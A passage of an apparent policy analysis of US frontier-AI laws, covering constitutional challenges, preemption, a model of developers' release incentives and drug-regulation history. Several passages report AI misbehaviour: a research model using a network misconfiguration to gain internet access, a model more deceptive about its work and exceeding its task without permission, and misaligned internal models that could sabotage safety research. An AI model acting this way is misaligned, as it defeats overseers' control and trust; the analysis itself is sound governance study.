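Less than three weeks later, the same Ninth Circuit judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned another California law, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and disinformation, and how often they had acted against it. A company without a definition could say so, but the court still held that the reports would reveal a company's views on contested political questions, and again applied strict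 scrutiny. California did not argue that the law could pass that test. The court left open whether the state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

Both rulings were preliminary, so the court decided only that the challengers would probably win.

### How an AI risk report compares

A developer challenging SB 53 could use much of this reasoning. The developer's safety framework and transparency reports are not advertisements, and besides facts they contain judgments about which abilities are dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough. California could not rely on SB 53 letting developers choose their own approach, because a similar argument failed in the X case. The confidentiality of the summaries of internal risks would not help the state much either.

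The state's best reply is that SB 53 concerns a different kind of risk. In the 2024 NetChoice case, the Ninth Circuit wrote that requiring businesses to measure and report some risks from their services "might not create a problem". The court objected because the risk in that case was that children would see speech the state disliked. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and how often testers got past a filter is a fact about a product rather than a political opinion.

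The developer could answer that a model helps with a biological weapon by producing words, so a report on that risk is also about speech. This argument is weak because the law covers expert-level help with killing people and excludes information available elsewhere. It would be even weaker for a cyberattack that a model carries out itself.

A court might uphold some parts of SB 53 and not others. The requirements to disclose incidents and test results seem fairly likely to survive a challenge. A requirement that developers explain why they accept a risk is more likely to be struck down, although readers need that explanation to judge the decision. Under strict scrutiny, California would have a strong interest in preventing mass deaths, but a developer could argue that a confidential filing would serve that interest with less compelled speech than publication.

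### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

The most relevant AI ruling so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In its motion, xAI also argued that the law was too vague and therefore unconstitutional on its face under the due process clause.

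On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not hold that the law was constitutional. According to Lawfare, he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its free-speech claim later, and he examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules.

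xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose decision could affect SB 53 as well. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

A developer fighting a release ban would probably first cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program online, but export rules required a government licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that his source code was protected speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Under the scheme, officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and courts could not review the result.

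The ruling is not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and never replaced it because the government relaxed the rules.

A free-speech challenge to a ban would most help a developer that wants to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. The state could reply that weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, and that the ban targets what the model can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

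A developer that only sells access to its model doesn't publish the weights, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument about a chatbot at an early stage of the case.

Unlike the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*, SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act did not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and only a judge could have stopped a release. If releasing a model is speech, an injunction against publishing its weights could still be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be invalid, and the state would need strong evidence of grave and immediate harm to justify it. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after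 others published similar information.

An approval requirement would resemble the *Bernstein* scheme more than a ban would. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also resemble it more than a ban would, because courts mostly could not review them at first.

### Whether "unreasonable risk" is too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a later ruling on the same children's privacy law, is developers' best recent precedent for a vagueness challenge. The law barred businesses from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The court held that this provision was probably too vague because it could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings.

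Some exceptions in the law depended on the "best interests of children". California pointed out that family courts use almost the same words. The court replied that a family judge studies the facts about one child, while a business would have to predict what was best for every child who might use its service.

A developer could make the same argument about "unreasonable risk". Negligence law uses reasonableness to judge one accident after it happens, but a release ban makes a developer apply it in advance to everything that millions of users might do.

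The state has a good answer to a vagueness challenge. The children's law left the harm undefined, while the first RAISE Act defined it with numbers and left only the acceptable level of risk uncertain. SB 1047 would have been harder to defend because it did not specify what counted as "mass casualties". In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal sentencing rule about "serious potential risk" because judges had to apply it to an imaginary typical crime. But the Court did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone did. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business rules with civil penalties than in criminal laws, though they are stricter if the law restricts speech.

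A legislature could fix a vague ban by listing the specific test results that would trigger it. Similarly, EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* notes that California could remove the vague words from its children's law and keep most of its substance.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify which state laws a federal statute displaces, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. Congress has so far refused to displace state AI laws in general. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

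*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is narrower. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or verification, and incident reporting.

| State rule | Example | Would section 9 displace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and risk reports | SB 53 | Yes, if its duties count as "new" |
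| Yearly outside audits | Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if its duties count as "new" |
| Incident reports | Amended RAISE Act | Yes, if its duties count as "new" |
| Approval by an outside body before release | None yet | Probably |
| Release ban that developers apply themselves | First RAISE Act | Not expressly |
| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 | Not expressly |
| General consumer protection law | California's Unfair Competition Law | No |

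The word "new" in the preemption clause could cause a dispute. Read literally, it might leave existing duties in place, including most of SB 53. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A court that gave weight to this account would read "new" to mean any duty beyond the federal ones.

A future state ban on releasing dangerous models has a reasonable chance of surviving. Section 9 does not list such a ban, and the ban would not require any report, audit or approval. The state would lose the reporting duties that usually accompany a ban, but its attorney general could opt in to receive federal verifiers' reports, which might contain evidence.

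One of developers' two main counterarguments would rely on Section 9, which lets states regulate how companies and individuals use AI, provided that this imposes no substantive duties on developers concerning "release". A developer could say this condition shows that Congress wanted to keep states out of release decisions. The state could reply that the condition limits only one exception, and that a rule outside the three areas needs no exception.

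The stronger argument is that a state ban would conflict with the federal system as a whole. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. A court might similarly conclude that Congress meant to leave release decisions to developers, subject to emergency orders. The bill does not state this intent, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that expressly preserves or overrides state release bans.

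The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was a greater threat to a state ban than the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from specifically regulating AI development for three years. Bullock quotes its definition of development, which included deciding before deployment whether a model met safety thresholds. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. Large developers would also have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and states might be unable to enforce their own requirements during that time.

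### The executive branch's campaign against state laws

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 called for an AI Litigation Task Force, which the attorney general described to Justice Department staff in a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

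These steps do not cancel any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that Congress has passed no statute supporting the campaign, so the task force depends on winning lawsuits.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* calls this apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the government argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorising discrimination based on race, sex and religion. That argument would not work against SB 53, which deals with catastrophes, and there is no public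 sign of a federal lawsuit against it.

### Which kind of law is more exposed

Existing rulings weaken reporting duties more directly than release bans. The Ninth Circuit has blocked two kinds of compelled report, and a challenger can attack an entire reporting duty because it raises the same free-speech question for every company. A release ban would affect open and closed models differently, so a developer would probably have to challenge it over a particular release. In the 2026 NetChoice case, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the entire children's law partly because NetChoice had not shown how the law applied to different businesses.

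Even so, a release ban is probably more likely than a reporting law to lose in court. SB 53 mostly concerns physical dangers and facts about products, and a court could strike down the few requirements that compel opinions while leaving the rest of the law in place. If a court found "unreasonable risk" too vague, or ruled that publishing weights is protected speech, it would strike down much or all of a release ban. Congress is a greater threat than the courts to state reporting duties, since the FRONTIER Act would replace them with federal ones but does not expressly displace a state release ban.

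## How each law changes a developer's choices

If courts uphold these laws, their effect will depend on how developers respond. A developer weighs what it gains from releasing a model against what it might lose, and each kind of law changes a different part of that calculation.

### A model of the release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model with weak safeguards. It can release the model now or spend five months improving the safeguards first. It will release now if

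G > P × min(L, A) + q × F + D

where:

- G is the extra profit from releasing now instead of in five months;
- P is the probability that the early release leads to a catastrophe;
- L is the harm the catastrophe would do;
- A is the most the developer could pay before going bankrupt;
- q is the chance that the state penalises the developer;
- F is the size of the penalty;
- D is what disclosing the risk costs the developer, because customers leave, insurers raise premiums or investors demand a higher return.

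The term min(L, A) means the smaller of L and A. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a purely profit-seeking developer ignores any harm beyond that amount.

In an illustrative case, releasing a model now instead of in five months earns the developer an extra $100 million in profit a month, or $500 million in total. During those months, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that does $1 trillion of harm, so the expected loss to society is $1 billion. The developer could pay at most $200 billion, so it expects to pay only $200 million in damages. Society would be better off waiting unless customers gain at least another $500 million from having the model early.

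In this hypothetical example, the attorney general has an 80% chance of winning under the release ban, and the fine is $10 million, the maximum for a first violation under the first RAISE Act. Under the reporting duty, an honest report costs the developer $50 million in business. If a court also orders the developer to withdraw the model, the order comes after one month, and refunds and lost customers cost another $150 million.

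| In millions of dollars | Extra profit | Expected damages | Expected fine | Disclosure | Withdrawal | Net result of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 500 | −200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +300 |
| Reporting duty | 500 | −200 | 0 | −50 | 0 | +250 |
| Release ban with a fine | 500 | −200 | −8 | 0 | 0 | +292 |
| Release ban with a fine and an injunction | 180 | −72 | −8 | 0 | −120 | −20 |

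The developer releases the model in every case except the last. The fine would have to exceed $375 million to change that decision. The injunction deters the release because it cuts the model's expected time on the market from 5 months to 1.8, so the developer would expect to lose money by launching.

The injunction deters this developer only if the chance of an order is above 75%. At 50%, the developer would expect to make $100 million and would release the model. But the order could still end the danger early, which a fine cannot do. It would reduce the expected time on the market to three months and the risk of an epidemic by about 40%.

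The reporting duty has a different weakness in this example, because the fine is small compared with what the developer would save by lying. The developer would save $50 million by hiding the bad result and risk a fine of at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company that cared only about these amounts would lie even if it was certain to be fined. Honesty therefore depends largely on other laws, on employees who might speak up and on the company's reputation.

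Developers also do not know P. Nobody can directly observe the rates at which a new AI will help attackers and defenders, so *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases and software security, uses a panel of language models to estimate them from benchmark results. The game's outcome depends heavily on the defenders' rates, which suggests that a developer can lower P by giving defenders early access. Semafor reported that OpenAI would at first limit GPT-6 Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities.

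### When disclosure changes a decision

Without an enforceable rule, a developer can choose which test results to publish, and hiding the bad ones can be profitable. In the simplest economic theory, developers would disclose their risks even without a law. The safest developer publishes its results to stand out. Customers then assume that the silent companies are worse, so the next safest publishes too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) explains that this "unraveling" requires free disclosure and quality that others can verify, and that it often stops partway.

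Someone also has to check what developers report. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) analyses a game in which commentators either pay to investigate a developer or risk making a bad recommendation. If an investigation costs more than a commentator gains from being right, a developer may lose little by being careless.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a related game in which users decide whether to trust an AI system. Users get the full benefit if the developer complies with safety rules and a smaller or even negative benefit otherwise, so they have a reason to avoid unsafe models. But most victims of a biological weapon would never have used the model that helped build it. A company that buys the model to write software may not care that it also helps terrorists, so D is probably smaller for catastrophic risks than for defects that customers notice.

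### Why liability falls short

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with rules that apply before one. He identified four considerations:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk;
- whether companies can pay for all the harm they might cause;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

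Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage because they know more about the risks than regulators do. It is also often cheaper to run, since courts act only after harm occurs. Rules become more attractive if companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or victims cannot trace it to them.

Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, but a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer. In the example, the developer ignores four-fifths of the possible harm. Victims of an epidemic might also struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Shavell's analysis therefore supports rules that apply before release, preferably ones that use what the developer knows.

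*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls a company "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims. Limited assets can also encourage precautions, because the company would otherwise lose the money it spends on safety to victims after an accident. This effect is small for rare catastrophes. If the chance of bankruptcy is one in 1,000, spending $10 million on safety reduces the damages a developer expects to pay by only $10,000 through this effect.

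Compulsory insurance could help more. The developer would pay for part of the expected harm through its premiums, and an insurer could charge less for better safeguards. Without a mandate, a company has no reason to insure against damages larger than its assets. But the developer in the example would need about $300 billion of cover, on top of its own $200 billion, before the expected cost of harm matched its profit. Insurers are unlikely to offer nearly that much for one model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the precedent of nuclear power, limits its argument to catastrophes that are still insurable. It suggests giving developers more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because the people operating them can then do less to prevent harm.

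### Testing less

A release ban can discourage a developer from testing its own models. Suppose the developer in the example thinks a new test has a one in four chance of going badly. Under a ban with a strong injunction, a bad result would cost it the $300 million it expected to make, so running the test costs $75 million on average. If it skips the test, the attorney general has much less evidence. A $10 million fine for skipping a required test would not be enough to make the developer run it.

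Under a reporting duty, a bad result costs the developer only the $50 million from disclosure, or $12.5 million on average. The developer is still tempted to avoid finding one, but the temptation is a sixth as large as under a ban. SB 53 adds to it by letting developers choose their tests, so a company can skip those likely to produce an embarrassing result.

Laboratory experiments give some reason for concern. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises research in which people who could divide money unfairly used uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair. The subjects were individuals, though, not companies with safety teams and regulators. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its Astra model for dangerous hacking abilities in 2026 and published the worrying conclusion, even though this obliged it to add costly safeguards. OpenAI was under a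 duty to report, and might have hesitated if the result could have been used to ban the model.

A law could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring particular kinds of test and presuming that an untested model is dangerous. A developer that skipped a required test would then be no better off than one that got a bad result. The law could also waive fines for a developer that promptly reports a bad result and holds the model back until it has fixed the problem.

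### Writing vague promises

Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, large developers have an incentive to promise very little in their safety frameworks, because the state can fine them for breaking those promises.

Bullock cites xAI's "barebones" framework as an example. But xAI had already published an undemanding framework in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law cannot be the only reason the company's framework is barebones.

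OpenAI keeps its legal compliance document separate from its more ambitious safety framework. In May 2026, it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). In that document, the company says it will keep using its older Preparedness Framework, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

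OpenAI's separate legal document came three months after the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework. There is no evidence that the accusation prompted it, and a separate document has the legitimate advantage of matching the law's terms. But if a court treated only the new document as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise in the older one without being fined for violating its framework. It would still be unlawful for OpenAI to mislead the public about its risks.

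Legislators could reduce the incentive by requiring every framework to contain a rule for stopping, as the EU's Code does. They could also make a weaker promise apply only to models the developer starts training after publishing the change. According to Bullock, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for frameworks, which would prevent a developer from complying with a few empty paragraphs.

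### Holding back safe models

A vague release ban can also keep safe models off the market, because a developer may fear that a judge will misunderstand the evidence. This is more likely for less profitable models. Suppose a mistaken injunction and fine against a harmless model would cost the developer the same as in the example. If the model earned $100 million a month, the developer would release it unless the chance of a mistaken order was almost 90%. If it earned $10 million a month, a chance above 25% would be enough to stop the release.

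The ban would most discourage developers from releasing models that earn them little money, including models they give away to researchers. These models may be worth much more to the public than the developer earns from them. An approval requirement could cause similar losses, since developers would have to wait for permission to release even safe models.

There is almost no direct evidence on how often this would happen with AI, because New York's brief ban is the only one that has taken effect. Companies that delay a launch also rarely reveal enough for outsiders to judge whether the model was safe.

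Clear tests would help, as would a way to get an official opinion before release. If the developer disclosed its evidence and the attorney general did not object within, say, 30 days, the law could protect the developer from fines for an honest mistake. A court could still issue an injunction to stop sales if new evidence showed the model was dangerous.

### Moving risk inside the company

A law that applies at release gives a developer a reason to keep its riskiest model for internal use, such as writing code or doing research, and sell a weaker one. SB 53 creates some of this incentive because only a release requires a public report. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have created less because they also restricted internal use.

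A model can be dangerous even if its developer only uses it internally. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model used for AI research could distort safety studies, hide vulnerabilities in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. They also describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

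Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release. In one such incident, on 20 September 2026, a research model still in training used a mistake in the network's settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

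These incidents show that release is a poor point to start regulating. They do not show that SB 53 shifted risk from release to work inside the company, because developers have to train and test a model before they can sell it, regardless of the law.

A better design would start the duties when a model gains a dangerous ability, or when employees first use it for sensitive work. Two suggestions from California's expert panel in November would also help. CalMatters reports that the panel wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and the government to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI.

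### Choosing a lenient auditor

Developers choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois act, and would choose and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so an auditor who writes a harsh report could lose next year's contract.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. METR has still published serious criticism of Anthropic, so the pressure doesn't always keep auditors quiet. The pressure may be stronger on a commercial auditor that depends on a few large customers.

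Assessors' access can matter as much as their payment. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

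Apollo Research says that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would give an employee who wants to report a hidden problem good reason not to contact them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

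A developer could also give the auditor a safer version of the model than the one it sells. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a more commercially useful model can do worse in an audit, which gives the developer a reason to swap versions. The law should therefore require proof that the auditor tested the version in use.

California's panel recommended licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Assignment addresses the conflict of interest better than licensing does, because a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The developer could still pay the auditor, but the state would have to make sure the auditor had enough expertise and access.

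### What OpenAI did without a ban

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on several models in 2026, although no law forbade their release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A model at that level might, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

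Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

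The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its task without asking the user's permission. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up a model with commercial value.

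This is good evidence that a developer can withhold a model without a release ban, but weaker evidence that developers will withhold models that threaten only outsiders. Customers do not want an agent that lies about its work or uses tools without permission, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly matched the public's interest in safety. A model that works perfectly for customers but also helps terrorists would be a harder test of whether developers will hold back without a ban.

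OpenAI made the decision two months after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, while California was investigating it. In the model's terms, the chance of a penalty and the damage from bad publicity were both unusually high. OpenAI might have made the same decision anyway, but a company under less scrutiny would have less reason to.

### Weaker promises to stop

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of developers' safety frameworks. Such a condition works like a self-imposed release ban. Anthropic has since removed its best-known condition, and OpenAI is rewriting the document that contains its own.

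Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered release as well as development. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

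Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, kept that structure. The company has moved from something like a release ban towards something like a reporting duty. SB 53 was already in force when the policy changed in February, but it did not prevent the change.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth much. Anthropic announced the change to its policy and gave its reasons, which was better than quietly ignoring the old policy. But the episode shows that a promise is a weak substitute for law if the company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome.

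OpenAI's commitments have changed less clearly. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

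That ban is less firm than it sounds because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. An internal group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

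The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI's level of safety still depends partly on what the least careful developer does.

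OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company still described the update as future work. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be stricter than existing laws, but it is still only a proposal.

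### Competition and the case for a common ban

A cautious developer may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. Suppose two developers face the decision in the example. If only one releases early, it gains $500 million: $400 million from taking the other's customers and $100 million from earlier sales. Each developer expects to pay $200 million in damages if it releases early. The table shows the first developer's result, in millions of dollars, compared with both developers waiting.

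| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −400 |
| Developer releases now | +300 | −100 |

Releasing now is better for the developer whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and each loses $100 million. Both would be better off, and the public would be safer, if a law made them wait. A reporting duty that cost each company $50 million for releasing early would not change either company's choice.

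Developers have made this argument themselves. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has also said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

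The argument suits companies because it excuses each of them for not stopping first. OpenAI's decisions in August and September suggest that a leading developer can tolerate at least a short delay. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration, and a pause that costs little for two weeks could cost a great deal over a year. A ban that applied to every developer would also avoid an antitrust problem, since competitors who agreed among themselves to delay their products might be sued.

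A ban protects the cautious developer only if it binds the rival too. If the rival is abroad and sells to customers the law does not reach, the cautious developer may still lose the $400 million. If courts enforce the ban too slowly, a reckless company can take the customers and pay the fine later. A reporting law such as SB 53 can protect a developer from rivals that hide their risks, but it does not stop rivals from accepting more risk. Anthropic and OpenAI could both comply with it while disagreeing completely about how much risk is acceptable.

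*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety requirements that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, presumably because the creator leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. This is a reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act, which would let states regulate how businesses use AI but stop them from imposing certain duties on the companies that develop it.

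## What drug, chemical, pollution and mining laws show

There is almost no direct evidence about bans on releasing AI models, but the United States has applied similar laws to other industries for decades. Congress made drug companies get approval before selling a new drug, let regulators restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", and required factories and mine owners to publish their pollution and safety records.

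### How drug approval began

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so a drug could be sold without the agency's approval.

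In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to clear it because the company had too little evidence about long-term toxicity. By late 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children.

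Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but some American patients still took it because companies could give an uncleared drug to doctors for testing with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors this way. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 624 pregnant women, and the doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten babies with birth defects were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

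Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated advertising since 1959. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed Kefauver's reforms without thalidomide. The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and no company could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. Companies also had to send the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people, and the agency could stop the trial.

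The rules on trials may be the most useful part of this history for AI. Thalidomide reached Americans through an exemption for testing, much as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an evaluation. A law that applied only when a product went on sale would not have covered either case.

### What approval cost

Approval required far more evidence than notification had. Seidman cites the company Parke-Davis, which sent the FDA 27 pages about one drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages about an anaesthetic in 1968.

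Companies also introduced fewer drugs with a new active ingredient, an average of 16.1 a year in 1963–70 compared with 41.5 a year in 1951–62. To estimate how much of the decline the amendments caused, the economist Sam Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. It fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

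Peltzman found little sign that the FDA had kept out only useless drugs, which could have made having fewer drugs good for patients. New drugs introduced before 1962 had mostly kept their market share in later years, which suggested that doctors who tried them had not generally found that they failed. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers some money on useless drugs but cost them much more in lost useful ones, for a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

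This argument depends on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found about a third of them ineffective, which suggests that many doctors had not noticed. The FDA's result is not fully comparable with Peltzman's, because the FDA reviewed all new drugs, while his main calculations left out new combinations of older ingredients.

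Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, safety tests had become more sophisticated, and researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries. These changes also affected Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

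Grabowski and his co-authors therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Using Britain as a control, they estimated that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug (by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3), which accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost. They chose assumptions that would understate the amendments' effect, so the true effect was probably between their estimate and Peltzman's.

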